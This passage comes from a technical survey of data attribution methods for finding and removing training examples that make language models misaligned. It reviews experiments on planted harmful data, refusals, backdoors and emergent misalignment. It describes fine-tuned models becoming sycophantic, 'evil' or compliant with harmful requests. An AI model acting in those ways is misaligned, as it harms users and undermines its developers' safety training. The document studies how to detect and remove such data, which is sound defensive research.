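They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets: extreme political opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and wrong solutions to school math problems. Half of each dataset was benign. A judge then rated the models' answers from 0 to 100 for two traits, evil and sycophancy.

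Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced both traits, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on every dataset. Training on only the highest-scoring 10–20% often produced a more evil model than training on the whole mixture. Qwen's evil score was only about 1 after training on the full insecure-code dataset, but around ten times as high after training on a subset chosen by influence. So a mixture that seems almost harmless as a whole can contain examples that would do much more harm on their own.

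The comparison probably understates what ordinary influence functions can do. Kowal and colleagues built their target by averaging the gradients of the few answers that showed the trait most strongly. Unlike Paulo and colleagues, they did not subtract the gradients of good answers, so features common to all answers remained in the target. This may explain some of the irrelevant text that ordinary influence functions found. For an answer that recommended violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law, the most influential groups of training text according to ordinary influence functions were about topics such as legal terms and tax relief. Concept Influence found groups about conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression.

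The researchers also tried removing whole groups of examples at a time. They formed the groups with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active on any one text. Concept Influence again did better, especially when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data.

The fastest activation method is about 20 times as fast as Concept Influence, even without counting the work of estimating the Hessian. It did well when the training data resembled the behaviour under test, as with extreme opinions and evil answers, but with incorrect mathematics solutions it sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. A method that measures only how evil a text looks will miss a wrong calculation, even if training on it makes the model slightly more evil.

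The ranking of methods also depended on the trait. For sycophancy in Qwen, comparing each training response with what the model would have written itself worked best on the opinion and medical datasets. Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic before fine-tuning, and the researchers suggest that this comparison identifies the examples that would make it more sycophantic.

### Finding a few unsafe examples among thousands

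In the experiments so far, at least half of the training data was harmful. Developers are more likely to face a large dataset with only a few harmful examples. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) hid 97 unsafe responses from the ToxicChat dataset among 41,573 ordinary conversations. They also added 127 examples in which the model refused a harmful request. The unsafe responses made up 0.23% of the total, although the paper gives the share as below 0.025%. In a second experiment, they used about 65 unsafe responses and 121 safe ones from the XSTest-Response dataset.

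The researchers ranked the training examples by gradient similarity to a target. Using the model's own harmful answers as the target worked poorly, because most of the tokens in a long harmful answer are harmless and outweigh the harmful ones. The researchers therefore ran a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, over the training data, had people check the flagged examples (fewer than 200 in each experiment), and used the confirmed ones as the target.

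On ToxicChat, 51 of the 100 examples that attribution ranked highest using Llama-3-8B's gradients were unsafe, compared with 46 for WildGuard. On XSTest-Response, attribution found 57 and WildGuard found 59. The ToxicChat result may overstate how well attribution works, because the target examples came from the same dataset that the researchers were ranking, so some of the 51 could be examples that a person had already confirmed as unsafe.

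The researchers then removed the top 100 examples and retrained. The table shows how often harmful test prompts produced an unsafe response.

| Training data | Llama-3-8B, ToxicChat | Llama-3-8B, XSTest | Gemma-2-9B, ToxicChat | Gemma-2-9B, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 93.3% | 50% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Filtered by Llama Guard 3 | 90.0% | 50% | 90.0% | 30% |
| Filtered by WildGuard | 90.0% | 15% | 80.0% | 20% |
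| Filtered by attribution | 86.7% | 5% | 66.7% | 15% |
| Ordinary conversations only | 66.7% | 0% | 83.3% | 70% |

Attribution gave the safest model in all four comparisons, but the tests used only 30 ToxicChat prompts and 20 XSTest prompts. Its lead over WildGuard was one to four prompts. The paper doesn't report a control that removes examples at random.

The last row shows that safety depended on more than the unsafe examples. Gemma did better when it trained on the filtered data than when it trained on ordinary conversations alone. The filtered data still contained refusals, which the ordinary conversations did not, so the refusals probably account for much of Gemma's improvement.

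Pan and colleagues separately tested attribution on gender bias, which safety classifiers are not designed to detect. They added 150 biased examples to 10,000 biographies labelled with occupations, then measured how much more often a model recognised male physicians as physicians than it did female physicians. The model's answers were a word or two long, so they could serve as the target directly. For Llama, 61 of the 100 highest-scoring examples were biased, and for Gemma, 67 were.

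Removing the top 100 examples and retraining lowered Gemma's gap from 0.08 to 0.02, the same as with unbiased data. Llama's gap fell only from 0.16 to 0.14, compared with 0.04 for unbiased data. Removing 100 examples chosen by text similarity instead raised Llama's gap to 0.28 and lowered Gemma's to 0.04. These inconsistent results suggest that small changes in this measure are not reliable.

### Telling unsafe examples from refusals

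Safety training data often contains refusals of harmful requests. These resemble unsafe examples because the request may be the same and only the response differs. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how much refusals interfere with detection in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark of attribution methods. For each of three sources of unsafe data, they hid 66 to 97 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, then repeated the test with 66 to 121 refusals added.

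The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the three sources. The detection score is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every other example, and below 0.01 on average for a random ranking. The last column is for the version without refusals. It shows how often the model fully complied with harmful prompts after the researchers removed the top 30 examples and retrained.

| Ranking method | Detection without refusals | Detection with refusals | Harmful compliance after removal |
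|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | – | 62% |
| WildGuard | 0.83 | 0.82 | 57% |
| Similarity of activations | 0.99 | 0.59 | 61% |
| Gradient similarity (LESS) | 0.63 | 0.37 | 50% |
| No unsafe examples added | – | – | 50% |

Adding refusals barely affected WildGuard but greatly reduced the detection scores of LESS and activation similarity. An accurate influence score ought to separate refusals from unsafe examples, since training on a refusal should make compliance less likely. The result suggests that the gradient comparison responds too strongly to the subject and style that the two kinds of text share. On the two smaller models in the benchmark, EK-FAC, a more elaborate method, scored lower than LESS in both versions and took more computation.

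The ranking in the last column is very different. Activation similarity found the unsafe examples almost perfectly, but removing its top 30 hardly changed the model's behaviour. LESS was the worst of the three at detection but gave the safest model. It also did better than WildGuard on both smaller models and for all three sources of unsafe data. This agrees with Paulo and colleagues' finding that an example's harmfulness and its effect on the model are different things.

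However, the size of the improvement is hard to believe. LESS removed at most 30 of the 66 to 97 unsafe examples, yet the model was on average as safe as one trained without any. The percentages are consistent with tests of only 10 or 30 prompts, each run five times. The query sets also contain 10 or 30 prompts, so the researchers may have tested the models on the same prompts that defined the target. That would favour LESS over WildGuard, which uses no query set.

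Jiao and colleagues also confirmed that the choice of target matters. Their original target was a set of known unsafe examples held out from the training data. When they switched to the model's own unsafe answers, the detection scores of LESS on Pythia-1B fell from 0.39, 0.72 and 1.00 for the three sources to 0.10, 0.01 and 0.00. A developer who has seen a model misbehave, but has no clean examples of the behaviour, may therefore get a useless ranking from this method. Contrasting good and bad answers, as Paulo and colleagues did, might avoid the problem, but neither team tested this on a few unsafe examples hidden in clean data.

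### Filtering data that nobody contaminated on purpose

Planted examples come from one source and tend to resemble each other, which may make them unusually easy to find. So Kowal and colleagues also tested their methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, about 2–3% of which are toxic. When they fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2-7B on the English conversations, its score on an instruction-following test rose from 38 to 67, and its evil score rose from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100.

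They then trained on only the conversations that each method ranked as safest. The fastest activation method gave the best result. With 5% of the data, the model reached the same instruction-following score of 67, and its evil score was 0.8, a reduction of 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This is encouraging for so little computation, but the reduction is small, and some of it may come from training on less data.

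OLMo 2's preference data also had unplanned contamination, which taught the model to comply with certain harmful requests. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, of the California Institute of Technology and Goodfire, traced it. They argue that unplanned cases are a better test than planted ones, because narrow fine-tuning leaves strong traces in a model's activations that may not appear in ordinary training.

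They also found the problem without knowing what to look for, whereas the other methods in this section start from a behaviour someone already noticed. For each of several hundred user prompts, they computed the difference in activations between the model's responses before and after preference training. For each preference pair, they computed the difference between the preferred and rejected responses. They then compared every prompt with every pair and grouped those with similar patterns.

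Some of the resulting groups reflected harmless changes, such as the model learning to put titles in bold or to give long replies to short greetings. Another group contained harmful requests that the model had begun to obey, matched with pairs in which the preferred response complied. The researchers still had to read the groups to decide which mattered, but this is far less work than reading 378,341 pairs.

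Once they had identified the behaviour, ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with their activation probe, $320 with gradient similarity and $500 with a language-model judge. Testing the rankings took much more work, because they had to repeat preference training on the full dataset for every intervention. They therefore tested removal for only one of the behaviours they had found.

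## What goes wrong when many examples are changed at once?

An influence score describes the effect of a small change to one example, but a developer repairing a model may remove thousands. The simplest way to predict the result is to add up their scores. The actual result of changing the examples together, called the group effect, can differ greatly from that sum even when every score is accurate. This is because the scores are based on the original dataset, and each removal changes how much the remaining examples matter.

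### The error for a mean

The size of the error is easiest to work out for a model whose only parameter is the mean m of its training numbers. The score of a number z is then z − m. Suppose a developer removes a fraction α of the numbers, and the removed numbers have a mean of s. Adding up their scores gives

predicted change = −α(s − m)

The removed numbers contributed αs to the old mean, and the others now share a total weight of 1 − α. The new mean is therefore (m − αs)/(1 − α), and subtracting m gives

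true change = −α(s − m)/(1 − α)

When the developer removes a fraction α of the data, the true change is 1/(1 − α) times the prediction. That is 1.01 times the prediction at 1%, 1.25 times at 20%, and 2 times at 50%. In the earlier example of 1, 2, 3 and 10, removing the 10 took away a quarter of the data, so the true change was −1.5/0.75 = −2.

The factor depends only on α, so the predictions still rank groups of the same size correctly, but they can misrank groups of different sizes. For example, if removing a tenth of the data has a predicted effect of 1.0, the true effect is 1.1, and if removing half has a predicted effect of 0.9, the true effect is 1.8.

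### The error for linear regression

In linear regression, even groups of equal size can come out in the wrong order. Let each row of the matrix X hold the features of one training example, and let r be the list of residuals, the differences between the true values and the model's predictions. X_S and r_S are the parts that belong to the removed group S. With squared-error loss, the changes in the fitted parameters are

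predicted change = −(XᵀX)⁻¹ X_Sᵀ r_S

true change = −(XᵀX − X_SᵀX_S)⁻¹ X_Sᵀ r_S

After the group is removed, the gradients of the remaining examples add up to X_Sᵀr_S, and the parameters have to move until the sum is zero again. How far they move depends on the curvature of the loss, which is XᵀX for the full dataset but XᵀX − X_SᵀX_S after the removal. The influence function still uses XᵀX, so it includes the removed examples' effect on how far the parameters move.

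In linear regression with one feature and no intercept, the true effect of removing a group of examples is the predicted effect divided by 1 − h, where h is the group's share of the sum of the squared feature values. Suppose group A has a share of 10% and a predicted effect of 0.3, and group B, of equal size, has a share of 70% and a predicted effect of 0.2. The true effects are 0.33 for A and 0.67 for B, so the predictions rank the two groups in the wrong order.

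In a model with several features, removing curvature can change the direction in which the parameters move as well as how far they move. Koh and colleagues studied this using the one-step Newton approximation, which uses the curvature of the remaining data and is exact for squared-error loss. They constructed groups of examples for which the influence function and the Newton approximation predicted effects of opposite sign. A developer who relied on the influence function in such a case would make the problem worse.

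### Redundant documents

Suppose two documents state the same fact, and either one is enough for a model to learn it. Removing one document changes nothing because the model can still learn the fact from the other, but if both are removed, the model won't learn it. A developer who tested each document separately would measure zero effect each time and conclude that removing both would also do nothing.

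An influence function would make the same mistake. Let a and b be the weights of the two documents, from 0 (removed) to 1 (kept), and describe the model's knowledge of the fact by

f = a + b − ab

The function f = a + b − ab, where a and b are the weights of two documents, equals 1 if either document is present and 0 if both are gone. The slope of f with respect to a is 1 − b, which is zero when the other document has its full weight. The same holds for b, so both documents get a score of zero. The joint effect comes from the product ab, which a sum of separate scores leaves out.

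Real documents overlap less neatly, but harmful training data can be highly redundant. In Paulo and colleagues' bad-advice experiments, training on a random 5% of examples produced about as much misalignment as training on the full dataset. Redundancy might help explain why Rosser and Lee saw so little effect from filtering OLMo's fine-tuning data.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* measures how redundancy affects attribution. The researchers fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on 50 invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns, and varied the number of differently worded documents that stated each fact. For a fact with N documents, they counted how many of those documents ranked in the top N.

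TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when each fact had one document, but fewer than 10% of the right documents when each fact had 50. EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. A random ranking would find 2% in both cases, and increasing the number of facts had a weaker effect, so the larger dataset alone does not explain the drop. BM25, the keyword-search formula, still worked well because each function had a unique name to search for, but harmful behaviour seldom comes with such a keyword.

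Removing one of 50 redundant documents may change very little, so a low score for each is not necessarily an error. But a developer who wants to erase the fact needs to find all 50. Results improved greatly when the researchers used the negative log-odds instead of the standard loss and averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. Several methods then found nearly all the documents for the made-up functions.

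They also tested the new loss by removing the top-ranked texts for real facts and retraining with eight random seeds. At the largest number of removals, accuracy on those facts fell by 40% with TRAK's new ranking, compared with 8% with its original one. Better scoring can therefore find groups of texts whose joint removal matters, though the scores still don't predict how large the effect will be.

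### How well summed scores predict group effects

Summed scores often work well on simple models, although the algebra shows that they can fail badly. Koh and colleagues tested them on five datasets: hospital readmissions, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and texts about chemicals and diseases. They trained a logistic regression model on each dataset and retrained it after removing each of 1,700 groups, which ranged from 0.25% to 25% of the training examples.

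The experiments used groups chosen to change the model a lot, in an attempt to make the predictions fail. In some groups, the examples shared a feature value or had similar gradients. Other groups consisted of the examples with the highest or lowest influence on a test example. The predicted and actual effects nevertheless had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. The predictions usually had the right sign but were too small, as in the case of the mean.

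The one exception was that the predictions did not consistently underestimate how much removing a group would lower the loss on a test example. A likely reason is that the loss flattens out as the model's prediction improves, which offsets the usual underestimate. A developer who removes harmful examples may therefore get a smaller improvement than predicted. Koh and colleagues also expect influence functions to overestimate the effect of adding examples or giving them more weight.

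They also looked at groups that arise naturally, predicting the effect of removing all the sentence pairs that a given crowdworker had written for a dataset. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of the text. Workers whose examples helped the model in some genres hurt it in others, so a group that is harmful by one measure may be useful by another.

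Koh and colleagues could not fully explain why the correlations were so high. They proved that when a group consists of identical copies of one example, the Newton approximation lies between the predicted effect and 1 + σ/λ times that effect, where σ is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction and λ is the strength of a penalty on large parameters. In their experiments σ was much larger than λ, so this bound allowed much larger errors than they observed. No such bound holds in general for groups of different examples. They left open whether summed scores would work as well for neural networks.

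### Adding a correction for pairs

Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, made two corrections to the predictions. They multiplied the summed scores by 1/(1 − α), where α is the fraction of examples removed, because each remaining example then has more weight. They also added a term that compares the group's average curvature with that of the whole dataset. This term is zero when the two are equal, as they are when the model only estimates a mean, and it increases the predicted effect when the group's curvature is higher.

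The single-feature regression shows how much such a correction can achieve. The true effect is 1/(1 − h) times the summed scores, and this factor can be written as a series:

1/(1 − h) = 1 + h + h² + h³ + …

An ordinary influence function approximates the true factor, 1/(1 − h), as 1. A second-order method uses 1 + h, where the added h accounts for interactions between pairs of examples. When h is 0.2, the second-order factor is 1.2 and the true factor is 1.25. When h is 0.7, the second-order factor is 1.7 and the true factor is 3.33, so the correction helps but is still far too small.

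Basu and colleagues tested their method with logistic regression, removing between 1.6% and 60% of the data. When they removed a random half of the training examples from a handwritten-digit dataset, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was more than 55% higher than with ordinary influence functions. Their method made little difference for small random groups. When the removed examples were all of the same digit, it raised the correlation by at least 15% at every group size.

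The correction did not solve the problem for neural networks. On a network with two hidden layers, both the ordinary and the corrected predictions were too small, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining. This is a discouraging answer to the question Koh and colleagues left open, although it comes from one small network.

The second-order correction also fails when more than two documents state the same fact. For two documents, the second-order term captures the product ab and correctly predicts that removing both erases the fact. If a third document also states it, the model keeps the fact until all three are removed. Removing any two has no effect, so the prediction would need a third-order term. With 50 documents, it would need a term that involves all 50.

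### Why the top-scored examples may be the wrong ones to remove

A developer usually wants the set of k examples whose removal changes the target most. The standard approach is to score every example once and take the k with the highest scores. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, proved that this can fail even in linear regression, and even when the effect of removing each example alone is known exactly.

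One cause is what they call amplification. The leverage of an example measures how strongly the model's prediction for it depends on its own training value. If c identical examples each have leverage h, removing all of them has

c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. Two examples with a leverage of 0.45 each have 11 times the effect of one when a developer removes both. As long as one remains, it holds the fitted line in place. Such a pair may be the best choice even though other examples have larger individual effects.

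The opposite problem is cancellation, where removing either of two examples alone may change the target in the desired direction, but removing both may achieve less than removing one. Removing the first example moves the fitted line, which changes the second's residual. If that residual changes sign, removing the second example can move the prediction back.

Hu and colleagues studied an adaptive method as a remedy. It removes the highest-scoring example, refits the model, computes new scores for the remaining examples, and repeats. Because the new scores account for earlier removals, the method can detect when a second removal would be counterproductive. For cancellation between two examples, they proved that the method finds the best pair if that pair includes the example with the largest individual effect.

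They compared one-pass and adaptive selection in three settings: a linear regression that predicts the strength of concrete, a logistic regression on simulated waveforms, and a two-layer neural network that classifies handwritten digits. The adaptive method selected more influential sets on average at every size they tested, and it did better on more of the individual test examples. The neural-network result is useful because the theory covers only linear regression, but the network is tiny compared with a language model.

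Re-scoring does not reliably solve amplification. If the best set is a cluster of similar examples and the example with the largest individual effect lies outside it, the first removal is a mistake that the method never reverses. Redundant documents are even harder to handle. In the two-document example, both scores stay at zero however many unrelated examples the developer removes, and one document gets a high score only after the developer removes the other.

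Hu and colleagues also criticise the linear datamodeling score because it relies on the assumption that the effects of individual examples add up. They ask whether some methods score well because they fit this assumption rather than because they estimate influence better. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a method can predict the effect of removing a cluster of similar examples.

### What influence functions estimate in a neural network

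For neural networks, even the influence score for a single example can be misleading. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) compared influence scores with the results of retraining without single examples, and divided the discrepancy into five parts. Three of these parts accounted for most of the discrepancy in every task they tried, including image classification and language modelling.

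The largest errors come from differences between what the formula describes and what retraining does. Influence functions describe a model that starts from its trained parameters and adjusts to the removal of an example. Retraining normally starts from new random values and can end at a quite different solution. Damping adds another difference, because it acts as a penalty for moving away from the current parameters. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so further training would change the model even if they removed nothing. Retraining can include that change, but influence functions leave it out.

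The other two parts are calculation errors, which come from treating a curve as a straight line and from solving the equations only approximately. For most networks these were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions fairly accurately estimate a different quantity: what would happen if an example lost its weight while the model's parameters and other predictions stayed close to their current values.

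This is encouraging for someone looking for mislabelled examples, who only needs to know which examples the current model depends on. It is less reassuring for a developer who plans to delete data and train from scratch. The scores may be a better guide to a short period of further training, because that training starts from the parameters the scores describe.

*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from the dynamics of training. A small change in one example's weight slightly alters the parameters after one step, which alters the gradient at the next step, and the new training run can drift further and further from the original. If the gap grew by 1% per step, it would be about 145 times as large after 500 steps. TracIn does not account for this drift, because it adds up the effect of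 each step as if the later steps would have stayed the same.

The researchers proved that the gap can grow at most exponentially with the sum of the step sizes used so far. They then measured the gap in BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to classify film reviews, and in ResNet, an image classifier. It grew exponentially in both. Both runs in each pair used the same data order and the same other random choices, so randomness was not the cause.

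They then tested how long influence scores remain useful. Starting from a saved model, they slightly reduced the weight of one training example at a time, continued training, and compared the resulting changes in test loss with the influence scores. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps and then fell quickly to around zero. For ResNet, it was lower from the start and declined steadily.

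These results concern single examples, whose effects are small and easily lost. A group's effect may be large enough to predict, which would explain how Paulo and colleagues reduced misalignment by filtering examples by their attribution scores and then repeating the whole fine-tuning run. MAGIC, which follows the whole training process, also predicted the results of full retraining well in tests by Quirke and colleagues.

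Schioppa and colleagues suggest using influential examples to correct a model quickly instead of fully retraining it. When a model misclassified an input, they found the 50 training examples most responsible, changed their labels to the correct one for that input, and trained for up to 50 more steps. For BERT, this corrected far more errors than relabelling random examples that had the same label as the wrong prediction. For ResNet, it raised the success rate by only 2%.

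### Influence that changes during training

An example can help a model at one stage of training and harm it at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, showed this in a small network that learned the features of animals and plants. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally one mammal from another. In the first stage, the training example for a dog helped the network learn about a sparrow, since both are animals. In the next stage, the dog example made the sparrow harder to learn, because the network now had to learn how birds differ from mammals.

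Lee and colleagues tracked these changes with Bayesian influence functions, which sample parameter settings near the current ones. When a network is about to change its way of solving a task, some of those settings belong to the old solution and some to the new one. This adds a term to the covariance between the losses on two examples, from which the method computes their influence on each other:

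π(1 − π) dᵢdⱼ

where π is the share of settings that belong to the new solution, and dᵢ and dⱼ are the differences between the two solutions in their losses on examples i and j. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 when the settings are evenly split and less than 0.05 when 95% of them belong to one solution. Influence can therefore rise sharply during a transition and fall again afterwards.

Retraining the network without the dog gave a similar pattern over time. The researchers also removed examples for short periods only, and this had the largest effect at the time of peak influence. They report sudden changes in language models too, for tokens such as brackets and other delimiters, as the models pass through known stages of learning.

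A score from the final checkpoint may therefore have the wrong sign for an earlier stage. Deleting an example from the whole training run removes its early benefit along with its later harm. If the harm occurs in only one stage, a developer might do better to omit the example just from that stage, though Lee and colleagues did not test this as a way to repair a model.

### Variation between training runs

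Random variation between training runs affects both the scores and the test of whether a removal worked. Paulo and colleagues got somewhat different influence rankings from different seeds, even with the same model and data.

Averaging the scores from several models reduces the noise. Hu and colleagues averaged scores from five copies of their neural network, and also averaged over five models when they measured the effect of a removal. Schioppa and colleagues instead recommend keeping the data order and other random choices the same in the runs being compared. This makes a small effect easier to detect, but a developer still needs to repeat the comparison with other random seeds to find out whether the effect holds more generally.

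Some scores are also noisy because they compare the gradients of examples from different classes. In *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023) compared the gradients of correctly labelled examples in classification tasks. The similarity was almost always positive for two examples of the same class. For examples of different classes, it was usually close to zero and as likely to be negative as positive. Their analysis shows that a small change in the model's outputs can reverse the sign of this cross-class similarity.

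Nguyen and colleagues scored each training example against each class separately and used the most harmful score. With most attribution methods, this approach found more mislabelled examples, and the results varied less. A query set that mixes several kinds of bad behaviour might cause similar noise. A separate target for each kind would be a reasonable precaution, although they did not test this on open-ended text.

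### Safeguards for removing data in bulk

Predictions are generally more accurate when data is removed in small steps. For the mean, removing 20% of the data at once gives a true change 25% larger than predicted. If a developer removes the same data in four equal steps and computes new scores after each, the true change at each step is only 5–6% larger than predicted. The new scores can also reveal cancellation and redundant documents that become important once others are removed.

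Hu and colleagues' adaptive method retrains the model after removing each example, which would take far too much computation for a language model. Removing a few percent of the examples at a time is a compromise. A developer could also save computation by briefly continuing to train the current model between steps, since influence scores are most reliable over short periods. The final test should still use the full training recipe, because the developer will use that recipe to produce the repaired model.

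Small steps have small effects, which are hard to distinguish from random variation. If the misalignment rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the difference between two versions of the data has a standard error of about seven points with one run each. With 12 runs each, the standard error falls to about two points, which is enough to detect a five-point drop but not a one-point drop, which would take about 200 runs each. It therefore makes sense to use the steps to update the scores and save the repeated runs for the combined result. Stopping at the first step that shows no benefit would be a mistake when the data is redundant, because the benefit may appear only after the last copy is removed.

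Developers should test the combined result on prompts that were not used in the scoring. This matters more with re-scoring, because every round selects examples against the same query set and so makes the result more likely to overfit to it. The tests should also cover behaviour that the developer did not mean to change. Min and colleagues' correction for length bias had a side effect of this kind, which their target could not show.

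## Why does targeted removal often do no better than random removal?

Most of the successful removals so far involved a distinct set of harmful examples, which researchers had often added themselves. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven behaviours that a model picks up from ordinary fine-tuning data. For every behaviour except refusing harmful requests, deleting the highest-ranked examples generally worked no better than deleting the same number at random.

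The attribution method may have ranked the examples poorly. Alternatively, the behaviours may come from most of the examples at once, or the model may have learned them before fine-tuning, which then only brings them out. A better ranking helps only in the first case, so a developer needs to know which explanation is right.

### Seven behaviours in ordinary fine-tuning data

Rosser and Lee started from a version of OLMo 3 7B that had finished mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. For OLMo 3, this stage used 100 billion tokens focused on mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. They fine-tuned the model with rank-64 LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data behind the released model.

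They then chose behaviours that changed during fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model used more bold text and other formatting, presented both sides of an issue, cited ethical frameworks, leaned liberal, favoured the Chinese government's positions, told users their feelings were valid, and refused harmful requests. For each behaviour, they wrote 100 test questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers.

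They ranked the training examples for each behaviour in four ways:

- EK-FAC influence scores.
- A linear probe, for which a larger OLMo model wrote responses that strongly showed the behaviour or its opposite.
- Activation shift, which compares how fine-tuning changed the model's activations on a training example with how it changed them on prompts that bring out the behaviour.
- A language-model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which read every example and rated it from −5 to 5.

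They deleted the top 10% or 25% of the examples in each ranking, repeated the fine-tuning, and compared the result with random removal. At 10%, no method clearly beat random removal except on refusal, and the methods did little better at 25%.

The probe seemed to succeed in one other case, reducing references to ethical frameworks. But that model scored like the original checkpoint on all the other behaviours too, so the fine-tuning had probably failed. A behaviour can also become rarer because the model has become a worse assistant, which was easy to mistake for successful removal in this setup. Even without any removal, only 49% of the fine-tuned model's answers passed a test for being usable assistant replies, compared with 98% for the released OLMo 3.

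The result for "your feelings are valid" is the most surprising. Just 50 training examples, about 0.2% of the total, contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet deleting 2,500 examples did not make the model say the phrase any less.

Rosser and Lee also deleted increasing amounts of data, following the judge's ranking for the habit of presenting both sides. The habit became rarer, but it declined just as quickly when they deleted examples at random. They tested only one behaviour and one ranking because the test took so long.

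One reader called the post's title mildly misleading. In the discussion, an author agreed that the work is not relevant to filtering pretraining data, where simply removing high-scoring documents had also done little to reduce toxicity.

### A test with a known cause

To check that their methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. Training on the mixture produced emergent misalignment, but training on the ordinary conversations alone did not. They then removed the 6,000 highest-ranked examples, so with a perfect ranking they would have removed all the risky advice and nothing else.

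| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Bad advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Linear probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| Known source of each example | 6,000 | 0.00% |

EK-FAC, the only influence function in the test, did just 1.8 percentage points better than random removal. The test had eight questions with 100 answers each, so that gap has a standard error of about 1.7 points from sampling alone.

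EK-FAC also removed 191 more bad examples than activation shift did, yet the resulting model gave misaligned answers twice as often. The bad examples it left behind were apparently more damaging on average. In the mixed-advice test by Paulo and colleagues, the remaining bad examples seemed less damaging on average. The target function may explain the difference, since Paulo and colleagues contrasted good answers with bad ones, whereas Rosser and Lee describe their target only as a set of queries.

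### Attribution compared with reading the text

Reading the data clearly worked better than attribution in this case, where the judge achieved a perfect result. Risky financial advice differs from ordinary chat in both subject and quality, and because it was the only cause of the misalignment, the judge only had to recognise it.

The test therefore favours a judge, and it doesn't show that a judge can tell which examples influence a model when the cause is less obvious. On the broad behaviours, the judge failed along with every other method. This may be partly because it was instructed to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference, hedging and uncritical acceptance. Only the description of the behaviour changed between cases, so the judge got these instructions even for bold text, which has little to do with deference.

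*Alignment Forecasting* provides better evidence for reading real fine-tuning data. The paper compares four versions of UltraChat: the full dataset, a random half, a version filtered by a language-model classifier, and a version filtered by the same kind of classifier with forecasts of what the data would teach. It measures the rise in misaligned answers after fine-tuning, counting any fall as zero. On a multiple-choice test, the forecast-based filter led to the smallest rise in all four models, although it tied with the plain classifier on one. However, the random half had a fixed size, so it is not a matched control for random removal.

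The costs don't clearly favour either approach. Rosser and Lee needed about two hours on eight H200 GPUs for EK-FAC, mostly to estimate the curvature, which they could reuse for other behaviours. The judge had to reread the whole dataset for each behaviour. The judge cost the most and EK-FAC the second most. The probe was much cheaper than the judge and was one of the two best methods for refusal. Retraining took more time and money than any of the scoring.

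### Are the scores to blame?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence scores are usually poor. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with LoRA on small datasets and checked whether each method ranked the expected training examples highest. In one test, they hid 20 harmful examples among 230 harmless ones. The harmful examples raised Llama's rate of complying with harmful requests from 0.24% to 90%.

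The table shows how often the top-ranked example was harmful and what share of the top 20 were. A random ranking would score 8% on both. LiSSA approximates the inverse Hessian by repeated multiplication.

| Method | Llama, top example | Llama, top 20 | Mistral, top example | Mistral, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.1% | 13.4% | 21.2% | 10.7% |
| LiSSA | 0.3% | 14.3% | 21.2% | 10.8% |
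| DataInf | 7.3% | 13.6% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Similarity of activations | 97.7% | 51.3% | 96.0% | 16.1% |

For one request about insider trading, DataInf ranked an example about recycling paper first, while activation similarity found instructions for identity theft. The influence methods did much better when half of the examples were harmful, with top-example scores between 82% and 95%. They were also fairly good at finding the examples behind a single backdoor (a phrase that makes a model misbehave), but much worse when the data contained three or five.

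Activation similarity is a weaker filter than its top-example scores suggest. On Mistral, only about three of the 20 top-ranked examples were harmful, so deleting those 20 would leave most of the harmful data in place.

These tests also assume that the examples most similar in kind to a response caused it, but the work on facts and bad advice gives reason to doubt this. Li and colleagues partly addressed the problem by training new models only on the examples that each method ranked highest. Activation similarity produced better models on two of the three datasets, emotions and sentence transformations. On the third, simple arithmetic, all the methods did about as well as training on the full data.

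They give three reasons for the poor results. One is the damping constant λ. They argue that if the loss curves in only a few directions, the damped inverse is close to 1/λ in every direction, so the influence score reduces to gradient similarity. LiSSA and gradient similarity were indeed almost identical in their results.

The argument is weaker in general, because the few curved directions may be the ones that matter. In a direction with a curvature of 0.9, with λ = 0.1, the correct factor is 1/(0.9 + 0.1) = 1, but the approximation ignores the curvature and gives 1/0.1 = 10. DataInf builds its curvature matrix from the training examples' gradients, so those gradients lie entirely within the curved directions.

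Another reason is that nobody knows when fine-tuning has converged. During training, the influence methods had low and unstable accuracy, while activation similarity remained accurate.

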